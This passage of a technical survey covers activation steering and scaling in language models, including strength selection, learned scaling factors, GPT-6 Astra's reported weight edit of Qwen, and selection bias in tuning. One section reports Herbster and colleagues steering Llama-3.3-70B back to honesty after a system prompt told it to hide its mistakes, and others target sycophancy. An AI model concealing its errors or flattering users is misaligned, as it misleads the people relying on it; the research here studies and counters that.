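Taimeskhanov and colleagues do not analyse scaling, but much of their argument also applies to it. The main difference is that scaling steers each activation with its own effective strength, (s − 1)dᵀh. At a single factor, some tokens may be past the peak of the response curve while others have barely moved. A curve averaged over many prompts therefore combines activations steered by different amounts, and its peak may not be the best setting for any one prompt.

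In a simplified model, when the scaling factor s is close to 1, the damage from scaling is proportional to (s − 1)² and to the average of (dᵀh)² weighted by the language model's sensitivity to changes along d. Because dᵀh is squared, a few activations with very large components along d can cause most of the damage.

Adding and scaling also differ at very large factors. Adding a huge multiple of d gives the same output for all prompts. Scaling the residual stream's component along d by a huge positive factor gives one of two outputs, depending on the sign of dᵀh at each token position, and leaves activations with no component along d unchanged. If the subspace has several dimensions, scaling preserves the activation's direction within it, so some information about the prompt remains.

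#### The two-step rule

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest setting the strength in two steps:

1. Find the largest strength at which the output has not clearly degenerated. Signs of degeneration include a few tokens taking nearly all the probability and the output no longer depending on the prompt.
2. Search below that strength for the setting that makes the target concept most common while keeping the rise in cross-entropy under a chosen limit.

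The first step takes little work because it needs no labelled data and no measure of the target behaviour. One can keep doubling the strength until responses to unrelated prompts start to look alike. With scaling, the prompts should include some whose activations have large components in the subspace, since responses to those will probably degenerate first. The second step is still a sweep, but over a much smaller range.

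### LocUS: a search with limits on damage

LocUS, the method in *Locus*, shows how a limit on damage affects the result of a search. It adds a vector to a few attention heads. To select them, LocUS first collects about 140 words that distinguish text with the target property from text without it. Each word or piece of a word has a direction in the residual stream that raises its logit, and LocUS tries to rebuild each head's output from the directions of at most 50 of the collected words. It selects the heads whose fit is more than two standard deviations above the average, which gave 33 of 960 heads for sycophancy in deepseek-7b. In each selected head, LocUS restricts the difference-in-means vector to a subspace based on 20 of the word directions.

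Tallini and colleagues split their data into three parts, using one to select heads and fit vectors, another to choose a strength, and the last to report results. The table shows their results for sycophancy, which another model scored from 0 to 100. The ordinary method adds a difference-in-means vector at every layer.

| Model | Sycophancy: unsteered | Ordinary | LocUS | Perplexity: unsteered | Ordinary | LocUS |
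|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 66.5 | 61.5 | 52.0 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 8.7 |
| deepseek-7b | 57.0 | 41.5 | 14.9 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 20.4 |
| Llama-8B | 80.9 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 9.4 | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| deepseek-67B | 75.8 | 58.2 | 54.4 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 9.4 |

The result for deepseek-7b is excellent on sycophancy and on MMLU, which barely moved (from 51.4% to 51.3%), but perplexity rose to 1.9 times its original value. The search ignores any rise in perplexity short of doubling, so it can select a setting that loses a lot of fluency for a small further drop in sycophancy. Using the same heads without the word subspace reduced sycophancy to 31.5 with a perplexity of only 12.7, which many users would probably prefer.

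On Llama-8B, LocUS made sycophancy slightly worse on the test questions and also raised perplexity. When Tallini and colleagues were choosing the strength, scores differed by less than two points across all strengths and all versions of the method, so the lowest score was probably noise, but the search had to return a strength anyway. They see the result as a failure of difference-in-means steering in general, since the ordinary method did not help either, but it is also a failure of the search rule. A better rule would include the unsteered model among the candidates and keep it unless the improvement from steering is clearly larger than the noise.

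The grid was also too short for deepseek-67B, where the search chose the maximum strength of 4 for both methods. At that strength, ordinary steering raised perplexity by only 0.2 and left MMLU unchanged, so a wider grid might have narrowed the gap between the methods. The grid's spacing also affected results. When the task was to make film reviews negative, LocUS did worse on Llama-8B than the version without the word subspace, because the next strength on the grid exceeded the perplexity limit.

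Perplexity on existing text is also an incomplete measure of damage. Tallini and colleagues computed it on the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia articles, which tests how well the steered model predicts human writing but doesn't directly test whether its own responses are fluent. Scoring the steered responses, as Herbster and colleagues do, is a useful addition.

### Different factors for different components

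When several components pass the causal tests, using the same factor for all of them may be a poor compromise, as it was when Glass and colleagues doubled the brevity direction uniformly. But 12 heads with five possible factors each have over 244 million combinations, too many to try. One can avoid this search by fitting the factors with gradient descent, or by grouping the heads into tiers by causal effect. Three tiers with five possible factors each have only 125 combinations.

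The causal ranking is a reasonable way to form the tiers, but the sweep should decide which tier gets the largest factor, because the tier with the largest causal effect already responds most to any given factor. Suppose removing head A lowers the logit difference by 2 and removing head B lowers it by 0.2. If the response is roughly linear, scaling both heads by 1.5 raises the logit difference by about 1 through A and 0.1 through B. Giving A a higher factor than B widens this gap and may push A into the range where scaling does damage.

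### Setting the strength from each activation

Another option is to fix the result of steering and calculate the strength needed to reach it. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PIXEL*, do this for additive steering. They choose a threshold τ for the cosine similarity between the steered activation and the target direction, then add just enough of the direction to reach it. If d has length 1, a = dᵀh is the activation's component along d, and B is the length of the rest, the amount to add is

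max(0, τB/√(1 − τ²) − a)

For h = (3, 4) and a target along the first axis, the cosine similarity starts at 0.6. A threshold of 0.8 requires the first coordinate to be 4 × 0.8/0.6 = 5.33, so the method adds 2.33. We can get the same result by scaling the coordinate by 5.33/3 = 1.78. In general, if a is positive, the factor that reaches the threshold is

s = τB/(a√(1 − τ²))

If a is zero, no factor will reach it. If a is negative, the factor has to be negative too.

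On TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions, Llama3-8B-Instruct chose the true answer to 46.3% of questions with PIXEL, 35.2% with a fixed strength of 1, and 28.7% without steering. Another fixed strength might work better than 1, so these results don't show that PIXEL's formula beats a sweep over fixed strengths.

The formula also requires choosing a threshold instead of a strength. Yu and colleagues used 0.85 and 0.9. They report good results over a wide range, with too little steering at 0.6 and too much near 1. These thresholds can require very large changes. If a direction makes up 1% of an activation's squared length, reaching 0.85 means scaling it by a factor of about 16, after which it makes up 72% of the squared length. PIXEL limits the damage by editing only one token position near the end of the prompt, in one layer or a few neighbouring ones.

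Herbster and colleagues use a rule that is closer to scaling. They train a classifier to separate activations from honest and dishonest responses, which gives a direction d and a boundary m along it. If an activation's component is below the boundary, they move it towards or past its mirror image on the other side:

h' = h + 2α(m − dᵀh)d

Otherwise, the rule leaves the activation unchanged. It is equivalent to centred scaling with s = 1 − 2α, except that it measures from the boundary instead of the mean and applies to only one side. A full reflection (α = 1) corresponds to s = −1. The rule avoids the sign problem of ordinary scaling because every activation it changes moves towards honesty. Activations already close to the boundary change only slightly.

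They compared the mirror rule with adding a fixed vector on Llama-3.3-70B, using a system prompt that told the model to hide its mistakes. At their best settings, both methods restored much of the model's honesty. But small changes in the layer or strength sharply reduced the fixed vector's effect, whereas the mirror rule worked over a wider range. The mirror rule also did less damage to general abilities and caused less repetition in long conversations. On MASK, a separate honesty benchmark, it raised the score from 53.6% to 75.5%. These results are some of the best evidence that a form of scaling works in a fairly large model, although another of their rules, which moves every activation below the boundary to one fixed value, scored higher on MASK (81.2%).

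### Steering fewer tokens

Most steering methods act on every token the model generates. In Prefix Steering, Zhu and Zhu add a vector only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next four. On OLMo 3 7B, this achieved most of the increase in safe responses that steering at every token did, and it preserved more of the model's general ability.

Results were similar across four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and five tasks. In two tasks, the model had to solve a maths problem and then give the answer in a certain format, so the effect of steering the first few tokens had to last through the reasoning. Steering throughout sometimes gave stronger control. Schedules that gradually reduce the strength sometimes did too, but they did not consistently improve both control and ability.

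A shorter intervention usually needs a higher strength. Zhu and Zhu work out how much higher for a single attention head. If adding λr at several positions has a certain effect on the head, adding βr at just one position j has about the same effect when

β = λ × (total attention to the steered positions) / (attention to position j)

For example, if the steered positions receive 40% of the attention and position j receives 5%, β has to be eight times λ. The match is exact if steering doesn't change the attention pattern. When Zhu and Zhu measured the head's output, this value of β gave the closest match of those they tried. But a close match may also reproduce the damage from steering everywhere, so it isn't necessarily desirable.

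The version for scaling also includes the components. If aᵢ is the attention to position i and cᵢ is its component along d, scaling only position j by s' matches scaling all the positions by s when

s' − 1 = (s − 1) × Σaᵢcᵢ / (aⱼcⱼ)

This suggests checking the size of the last prompt token's component before scaling that token alone. If the component is close to zero, the required factor is very large, and an additive vector is probably a better choice. The experiments tested only four strengths, each ten times the one before, so a finer grid might change how the short and long interventions compare.

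### When the factor acts like a switch

For some targets, increasing the factor stops making a difference almost immediately. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) reports this for scaling attention keys, the vectors that an attention head computes for each earlier token. The head takes the dot product of each key with a query vector from the current token, and a higher dot product means more attention to that earlier token.

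Suppose an instruction token has a score of 1 and one other token has a score of 2. The instruction token then gets 27% of the attention. Multiplying its key by 2 raises this to 50%, multiplying by 4 raises it to 88%, and multiplying by 10 raises it to over 99.9%. Higher factors hardly change it. If the instruction token's score is negative, multiplying its key by 10 instead removes nearly all the attention it had.

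In Kang and Kim's experiments, accuracy was about the same for all factors from 10 to 100,000. Changing the number of layers in which they scaled the keys gave much more gradual control. Their method, DIRECTER, fixes the factor at 100 and varies the number of layers for each token it generates:

1. It ranks the layers once per prompt, by how much scaling each one changes the outputs of attention throughout the model.
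2. For each new token, it scales the keys of the instruction in all layers and finds the most likely next token.
3. It accepts that token if the unsteered model considers it at least half as likely as its own favourite.
4. If not, it halves the number of scaled layers, keeping those at the top of the ranking, and tries again. If no version passes, it uses the unsteered model's prediction.

On IFEval, which tests whether responses obey instructions such as avoiding commas, DIRECTER raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 77.5% to 81.8%. When Kang and Kim fixed the number of scaled layers, scaling one or two helped slightly, but scaling more made accuracy fall steeply. On maths problems that required answers in a particular format, DIRECTER raised the rate of correct formatting from 79.2% to 99.1% and the rate of correct answers from 82.7% to 86.9%. PASTA, an earlier attention method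 that Kang and Kim had tuned on IFEval, formatted answers correctly at a similar rate but got only 62.7% of them right.

The ranking of layers explains part of the improvement. Accuracy on IFEval was 80.2% with a random ranking and 79.0% with the ranking reversed. Scaling random tokens in the prompt instead of the instruction gave 79.2%, which is above the baseline by not much more than the variation between runs. About 60% of the gain therefore seems to depend on scaling the right tokens. The method slows generation by about 16%.

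DIRECTER scales whole key vectors, so its results don't directly show how to scale a subspace of the residual stream. But the check in step 3 could work with any kind of scaling. When Kang and Kim added it to two other steering methods, it reduced the damage from overly strong settings.

### Does a larger factor mean more of the same thing?

People who sweep the scaling factor usually assume that a larger factor produces more of the same behaviour until the damage outweighs the effect. Hewitt's vector steers for a different task at each of four strengths, and only for that task. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment. This result casts doubt on the assumption and directly contradicts the idea that the size of a component measures the intensity of a single concept.

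One could object that a vector trained to have this property is unnatural. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are odd objects too, and that anyone who distinguishes natural from unnatural directions should define the distinction precisely. The objection is still partly valid for difference-in-means directions, because Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the target concept mostly became more common as they increased the strength of such directions. But even then, the words the model is most likely to produce change with the strength, from "happy" to "ecstatic" in the example above.

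Someone who wants to use a factor of 3 should therefore test 3 itself, even if 2 and 4 both worked well. With scaling, they should also check whether the same factor produces several different behaviours. This could happen with a direction like Hewitt's, because doubling components that range from 0.5 to 4 adds anything from 0.5 to 4 along the direction. They can group the tuning prompts by the size of their components, measure the behaviour in each group and read some of the responses.

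Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer the model toward a different task but, when added together, steer it toward an unrelated third task. Scaling factors that work well for two subspaces separately may therefore fail together, so each combination needs to be tested before use.

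## Learning the scaling factors by gradient descent

Trying every combination of factors soon becomes impossible, but gradient descent can fit hundreds of them at once. It starts with every factor at 1, runs the model on some examples, and measures how far the output is from the desired one with a loss function, L. A backward run then gives the rate at which the loss changes with each factor. For a factor on the projection Ph, this rate is

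∇L · Ph

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scaled activation. An optimiser moves each factor slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats. The same kind of product gives the quick estimate of a causal effect used in the search for subspaces. That estimate can be badly wrong for large changes, whereas gradient descent takes small steps and recalculates the rate after each one.

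### Is this training?

Many people would reasonably call this training, because it needs examples, a loss, a learning rate and repeated gradient steps, and the factors can overfit the examples. If the scaled vector is the output of a linear map, fitting a factor is also equivalent to fine-tuning its weights within a very narrow range of changes.

Sprocket Lab's *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* (2025) orders steering methods by how freely the change to an activation h can depend on h. The simplest methods add a fixed vector. ReFT makes the change a linear function of h, and more flexible methods compute it with a small neural network. The most flexible option adds the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's, which reproduces the fine-tuned activation exactly. A fitted scaling factor is near the simple end, because the change (s − 1)Ph is linear in h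 and has only one free parameter.

Steering and fine-tuning are therefore not sharply distinct, but they differ in practice. Steering leaves the original weights frozen, and the user can later strengthen, weaken or reverse the whole intervention without fitting it again. It is fair to describe this as steering without fine-tuning, although learning the scaling factors is still a form of training.

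### Activation scaling and its objective

Stoehr and colleagues introduced this way of fitting factors throughout a model in 2024, under the name activation scaling. They multiply whole activation vectors, not projections onto a subspace:

h' = h(1 + βα)

Here α is a learned number for one layer, one token position and one site (the attention output, the MLP output or the residual stream after the layer). The user sets β, a single strength for the whole model. When β = 0, nothing changes. If α is 0.5, the scaling factor is 1.5 when β = 1 and 0.5 when β = −1.

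One of their prompts falsely claims that Poland's capital is London, as in Yu and colleagues' experiment, and then asks for the capital. The multipliers should make the model answer Warsaw when β = 1 and London when β = −1. They should also leave other tokens alone and change as few places as possible. The objective has one term for each of these aims.

The effectiveness term uses the logit difference between the two cities. For each prompt, the penalty is

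max(0, London − Warsaw + m) at β = 1, plus max(0, Warsaw − London + m) at β = −1

where each city's name stands for its logit and m is a margin. Suppose that m = 1, that Warsaw leads by 0.4 when β = 1, and that London leads by 3 when β = −1. The penalty is 0.6, because Warsaw's lead is 0.6 short of the margin. With m = 0 there would be no penalty, and learning could stop once the answer had barely flipped.

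The faithfulness term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the steered model's next-token probabilities from the original model's. It is zero if the two are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose the original model gives London 60%, Warsaw 30% and all other tokens 10% in total. If steering swaps the two cities' probabilities, the divergence is 0.21. If it instead gives Warsaw 60% and London 5%, and raises the other tokens proportionally to a total of 35%, the divergence is 0.73.

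Stoehr and colleagues define a faithful intervention as one that affects only the answer tokens, but this term also covers the answer tokens, so it penalizes even a perfect swap by 0.21. Effectiveness and faithfulness therefore conflict to some extent whenever the answer has to change.

The minimality term is an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of all the α's. Reducing an α from 0.1 to 0 lowers the penalty as much as reducing another from 1 to 0.9, so the penalty pushes α's that have little effect to zero. On the Poland prompt, it should leave most of the model unchanged and concentrate the scaling at a few places, such as the token "London". Two weights, λF and λM, set the importance of faithfulness and minimality relative to effectiveness.

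### Results on GPT-2 and Pythia

To compare scaling with adding, Stoehr and colleagues used the same objective to learn a vector v at each place, with the update h' = h + βv. For a 19-token prompt and one site in each of GPT2-XL's 48 layers, scaling requires learning 48 × 19 = 912 numbers. Adding requires learning 1,459,200, because each vector has 1,600 dimensions.

They tested both methods in GPT2-Small on false statements about capitals and on sentences where the model has to work out who receives something. They tried many values of the margin and the two weights, then took two measures at a time and looked at the frontier, the results that no other result beat on both. Each method produced about half of the frontier for effectiveness and faithfulness, while scaling produced about 85% of the frontier for effectiveness and minimality.

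The 85% partly reflects the measure of minimality, which counts learned parameters with an absolute value of at least 0.01. In GPT2-Small, changing one place takes one parameter with scaling but up to 768 with a vector, so a vector can look far less minimal even if it changes the same places. Counting the changed places would be a fairer test of whether scaling is more localised.

The multipliers are easier to interpret than the vectors. In GPT2-XL, on a sentence where "Tom" was the right answer, the multipliers strengthened activations at "Tom" around layers 15 to 20 and weakened those at "Anne". Stoehr and colleagues fitted the vectors five times on one prompt and got different directions each time, although the lengths were more consistent. In Pythia-1.4b, the learned multipliers for the last token picked out many of the same attention heads as the method Yu and colleagues had used to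 find their Warsaw head.

Scores from causal tests can also serve as scaling factors without gradient descent. Stoehr and colleagues used activation patching and attribution patching scores as α in the formula and adjusted only β. Both sets of scores flipped the answer on the original prompt and on a prompt about another country. This is a small demonstration, but it suggests that such scores are a reasonable starting point for learning the factors.

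The next table shows how well the methods generalised in GPT2-Small after training on the prompts about capitals. The score is the negative of the effectiveness penalty, computed with no margin, so 0 means the answer always flipped correctly in both directions. In "dynamic scaling", the scaling factor depends on the activation.

| Method | Training prompts | Test prompts | New template |
|---|---|---|---|
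| Scaling | −0.99 | −1.57 | −2.66 |
| Adding vectors | −0.06 | −0.12 | −2.16 |
| Dynamic scaling | −0.11 | −0.30 | −2.10 |

In this table, the vectors beat ordinary scaling on all three sets, and they lost only 0.06 from training to test prompts, compared with 0.58 for scaling. Stoehr and colleagues still suspect that the vectors overfit because they have so many parameters. Across their wider search, the vectors did lose a lot of effectiveness between training and test prompts, and in this table they lost more than scaling did on the new template (2.10 compared with 1.67).

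Scaling scored poorly even on its own training prompts, which suggests that it was too restricted rather than overfitted. All the methods in this comparison used the same margin and penalty weights, which may have suited vectors better. The largest models in these experiments had about 1.5 billion parameters, and both tasks had single-token answers, so the results provide little evidence about steering long responses.

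### Letting the activation set the factor

Ordinary activation scaling has a separate α for each token position, so it can't handle a prompt longer than those it learned from. Even at the same length, a new template can put the important word somewhere else. Stoehr and colleagues' dynamic version replaces the separate α's with one learned vector g for each layer and site:

α = gᵀh / ‖h‖

At every token, g acts as a probe that measures how closely the activation matches a learned direction, and the result sets the scaling factor. With g = (1, 0) and β = 1, the activation (3, 4) has α = 0.6, so it is scaled by 1.6 to (4.8, 6.4). The activation (−3, 4) has α = −0.6, so it is scaled by 0.4 to (−1.2, 1.6). Dividing by the length of h means that only the direction of h matters, so α can never exceed the length of g.

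Because every token position uses the same g, the method works on prompts of any length and can detect the relevant word wherever it appears. In the GPT2-XL example, it would need 48 × 1,600 = 76,800 numbers, 84 times as many as ordinary scaling but a nineteenth as many as the vectors. It did much better than ordinary scaling on all three sets in the table. But every method did badly on the new template, so a method that can run on new prompts won't necessarily steer the model well on them.

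Dynamic scaling multiplies h by a number that depends on h, so the edit isn't linear and can't become a fixed change to a weight matrix. *WAQS* (2026) describes a form of input-dependent steering that can become a fixed change, because the change to the activation is still a linear function plus a constant. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) also varies the steering strength with the context, to steer only when necessary.

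### Learned neuron factors in vision-language models

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, applied the idea to larger models that take images as well as text. They fitted a separate factor for each selected MLP neuron in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The tasks were answering questions about images, reading text in images, captioning images and matching them to descriptions. They used 7,000 images to find the neurons, 2,000 to fit the factors and 3,000 for testing.

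To find the neurons, they replaced each attention head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer, and kept the heads whose replacement lowered performance the most. They then ranked neurons by how much less each one promoted the right answer when those heads were replaced. Switching off the top 1% of neurons lowered performance by 18.4% on average in LLaVA and 21.9% in Qwen, compared with 1.2% and 2.0% for random neurons. They scaled only the most influential group within that 1%.

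The loss combined errors on the task with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. This penalty is largest when the steered model gives a low probability to outputs that were likely under the original model. Stoehr and colleagues used the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which is largest when the steered model gives a high probability to outputs that were unlikely under the original. The table gives the average of the four task scores, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

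| Factors | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 62.6 |
| 2 for every chosen neuron | 57.7 | 62.9 |
| One shared factor, found by grid search | 58.7 | 63.1 |
| Learned, random neurons | 57.2 | 62.5 |
| Learned, chosen neurons, no KL penalty | 57.8 | 62.8 |
| Learned, chosen neurons, KL penalty | 59.5 | 64.0 |

Wang, Hu and Jiang attribute the gain over grid search to giving each neuron its own factor. But without the KL penalty, individual factors did worse than a single shared one in both models. Individual factors seem to help only when training also keeps the steered model close to the original. Wang, Hu and Jiang also tried LoRA with the same limited resources and found it ineffective.

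The absolute gains may be overstated, because the test images seem to have helped choose the neurons. Wang, Hu and Jiang say that they switched neurons off, measured the damage on the test images, and used that damage to choose which group to scale. The comparison between learned and shared factors is less affected, because both used the same neurons.

On other datasets, the learned factors raised the average only from 51.0 to 51.5 in LLaVA and from 57.0 to 57.3 in Qwen. Refitting the factors for the same neurons on a fifth of the new data raised the averages to 52.6 in LLaVA and 57.9 in Qwen. The choice of neurons therefore seems to carry over to new data better than the factors do.

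### GPT-6 Astra's edit of Qwen

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B to stop its reasoning loops. Astra had a Python session with access to the weights and could run the model forward 50 times, but it could not use gradients, so it found the edit by search. Other researchers have since replaced parts of that search with learning.

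*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) describes the edit. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. Astra then subtracted the average residual stream on the productive texts from the average on the looping ones, scaled the result to length 1 to get a loop direction u, and edited the MLPs in layers 15 and 19.

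If a is the vector of neuron values, an MLP outputs Wa, and each column wⱼ of W is the output vector of one neuron. For each selected neuron, Astra replaced wⱼ with

wⱼ − k(uᵀwⱼ)u

where k is a number it chose. The MLP's output becomes

Wa + (vᵀa)u

where vⱼ is −k(uᵀwⱼ) for a selected neuron and 0 for any other. The change always lies along u, and its strength, vᵀa, is a linear function of the neuron values, which is why ZhiW calls the edit steering.

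The edit is also a case of scaling. If it covers every neuron, vᵀa equals −k times the output's component along u, so the edit multiplies that component by s = 1 − k. If it covers only some neurons, it multiplies their combined contribution along u by s. The table gives the equivalent scaling factors for some of Astra's trials on maths training problems.

| Neurons edited in each layer | Factor s along u | Accuracy |
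|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | about 9% |
| All | 0 | 33% |
| All | −1 | 43% |
| All | −2 | 48% |
| 64 | −5 | 55% |

Removing the loop component helped, and reversing it helped more. Editing along a random direction gave only 12.5%. Astra used a new batch of problems for each trial, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

A factor of −5 pushes the model away from looping only where the selected neurons write a positive amount along u. If they write −1 on some token, the edit turns this into +5, which pushes the model towards looping. Astra reduced this risk by selecting the 64 neurons in each layer that wrote the most along u on looping text.

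The final edit changed 0.016% of the weights and raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of easier maths problems, rose from 13.8% to 67.1%, and the IFEval score for following instructions rose from 21.0% to 62.3%. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that the share of MATH-500 answers that reached the 32,768-token limit fell from 93% to 33%.

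Most of the gain probably came from letting the model finish its answers, not from making it better at maths. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the maths score only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) also cites an independent re-run in which the unedited Qwen scored 44–52% on MATH-500 with its long reasoning mode off, as it is by default. Maier points out that Astra had only one run for each budget of forward passes, and that the run with 25 passes reached just 14.1%.

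#### Weight editing or steering?

Takehi and colleagues see the edit as evidence that advanced language models can "natively" read and write the weights of other networks. They call this weight-space programming and predict that language models will soon optimise networks by reasoning about their weights. ZhiW and co-authors at UC San Diego reply that Astra acted like a clever researcher, combining existing steering techniques with synthetic data. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, honnibal (2026) objects that Astra improved Qwen by writing Python programs and that only some of the post's other experiments relied on reading raw weights.

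The same edit is both a change to the weights and a form of steering, so the algebra can't settle this dispute. The way Astra found the edit favours the steering interpretation. Astra took the direction from activations, chose the neurons by their output on looping text, and set the strength by trial and error. None of these steps required working out what the network does from the raw weights. The objection does not apply to experiments in which Astra wrote small game-playing networks from scratch, without running them.

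#### Learning when to push

According to Barry, Astra took 15 minutes to find u and about 8 hours to find v, the vector that sets the strength of the push. Its formula for v is restrictive because it weights each selected neuron by how much the neuron writes along u. A neuron that is active only during loops but writes almost nothing along u would be an excellent warning sign, but the formula gives it almost no weight. ZhiW and co-authors removed this restriction by keeping u fixed and training v, which they call a sensing vector. This improved the results, which is consistent with the formula having been too restrictive.

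Barry found v by linear programming, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. The constraints require a push away from u of at least a certain size on tokens inside a loop, and almost no push on productive tokens. Among the vectors that come closest to meeting these constraints, the program favours those with a small sum of absolute values. These aims closely match effectiveness, faithfulness and minimality in activation scaling, but they apply to the size of the push instead of the model's output. Barry then kept eight neurons per layer and solved the problem again using only those.

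| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's u | 16,291 | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, u from Qwen's own responses | 16,271 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |

With Astra's direction, the linear program did about as well on maths while changing an eighth as many weights, and each solution took about a minute. The direction from Qwen's own responses did slightly worse. This agrees with ZhiW's finding that the synthetic texts work better, though the gap here is small.

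*A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) used gradient descent to change the weights themselves, training only the 140 to 139,750 weights with the largest gradients on Qwen's own correct answers to maths problems. Training took 2 to 9 minutes on one GPU, and 50 examples were enough. The changes were concentrated on one channel in each of the first three layers, a coordinate whose value barely varies from token to token. Multiplying a nearly constant number has almost the same effect as adding a constant, and Syed matched the accuracy of such an edit by adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model. Gradient descent may therefore learn what is effectively additive steering, even when the edit could depend on the input.

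With Astra's original test settings, Syed's edits did better than Astra's at every limit up to 16,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, they scored 39.5% on MATH-500, compared with 6.7% for Astra's edit. At 32,000 tokens, Astra's edit scored 52.1% and Syed's about 46%. Adding the largest of Syed's edits at half strength to Astra's raised the score to 62.2%, with half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone.

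## Preventing overfitting to the tuning data

Scaling can overfit even though it trains no weights, because someone chooses the layer, subspace, factor, token positions and prompt format by comparing scores on a tuning set. Each score depends partly on which prompts happen to be in that set, so picking the highest score favours settings that were lucky as well as good. Because of this selection bias, the chosen settings usually score lower on new data than on the tuning set.

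### Counting the choices

Suppose a pipeline compares 32 layers, subspaces with 1, 2, 4 and 8 dimensions, five scaling factors, three sets of token positions and two prompt formats. Testing every combination means comparing 32 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 3,840 settings. Tuning one choice at a time takes much less compute, but it still compares 46 settings. Rewording the judge's instructions after seeing some results adds more choices, which people rarely count.

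Published sweeps can test many settings on little data. Herbster and colleagues swept all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B with five to seven strengths per method, or 400 to 560 settings, and list 40 prompts for one task and 112 for another. They argue that a small set is enough because scores vary much more between layers than at a single setting. That is a good reason to use a small set to find a layer, but the best setting's score on that set still overestimates, on average, its performance on new prompts.

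### How large is the bias?

Suppose that we score ten factors on 1,000 items. None has any true effect, but each changes the correctness of 10% of the items, half of them for better and half for worse on average. The change on one item is then +1, −1 or 0, with a variance of 0.1. The standard error of a factor's average change is

√(0.1/1,000) = 0.01

or one percentage point. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best factor will look about 1.5 points better than no steering. With 50,000 items, the same calculation gives only 0.2 points. The table extends it to other cases.

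| Settings compared | 100 items | 1,000 items | 50,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 points | 1.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 100 | 7.9 points | 2.5 points | 0.4 points |
| 1,000 | about 10 points | 3.2 points | 0.5 points |

A large tuning set reduces the bias more than a short list of settings does. Comparing 100 times as many settings roughly doubles the bias, whereas tuning on a hundredth of the data multiplies it by ten.

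Neighbouring factors have correlated errors, because s = 1.4 and s = 1.5 change mostly the same answers. If every pair of factors has an error correlation of ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9, this reduces it from 1.5 points to about 0.5. Errors shared by all the factors move their scores up or down together, so they don't affect which one scores highest. But they can still inflate the reported gain if someone reports a gain whenever steering beats the unsteered model and no change otherwise. Under that rule, even a single factor with no real effect shows an average gain of 0.4 points on 1,000 items.

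Strong factors also have noisier scores. The score of a factor that changes 40% of the answers has a standard error of 2 points, compared with 0.3 points for one that changes 1%. If neither has a real effect, the strong factor is much more likely to get the top score. Selection bias therefore favors extreme factors, which also tend to do the most damage.

Feng and colleagues picked the best of 32 coordinates on 3,270 yes-or-no questions. By the same arithmetic, if each coordinate changed 10% of the answers independently, luck alone would add about 1.1 points. That is much less than their 4-point gain over the unsteered model, but more than their 0.8-point lead over the competing method.

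### Evidence from tuned classifiers

Most direct measurements of this bias come from ordinary classifiers. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and Borboudakis (2018), in *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation*, give a short proof that it can't be negative. If mᵢ is the measured score of setting i, then

E[max mᵢ] ≥ max E[mᵢ]

The left side is the average score of the apparent winner, and the right side is the true score of the best setting.

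Varma and Simon (2006) show in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* how severe overfitting to the tuning data can be when there is little of it. They generated data sets of 40 samples with 6,000 random features, so no classifier could do better than a 50% error rate. They tuned each classifier by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, changing the test part each time. The best setting appeared to have an error rate below 30% in 18.5% of the data sets for one kind of classifier and in 38% for another.

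The bias is much smaller in typical deep learning experiments. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models, using eight architectures on each of five benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 settings and chose the best one twice, once on the test set and once on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set inflated average accuracy in all 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark, but in 35 of them by less than one standard deviation across runs. The inflation was 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, an image benchmark with a pool of 60,000 examples, and 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a language task with a pool of 2,767.

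Tuning every architecture on the test set changed the rank of only 2 of the 40. When the architectures were tuned that way one at a time, with their rivals not tuned on the test set, 18 overtook a rival. This unfair comparison is more relevant to steering, because an unsteered model has no scaling factor to tune, so tuning on the test set inflates only the steered model's score.

### Separate data for each step

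The most important protection is to divide the data into three parts before looking at any results. One part is for finding subspaces, another for choosing layers and scaling factors, and the last for reporting results. Related items, such as two wordings of one question, should stay in the same part.

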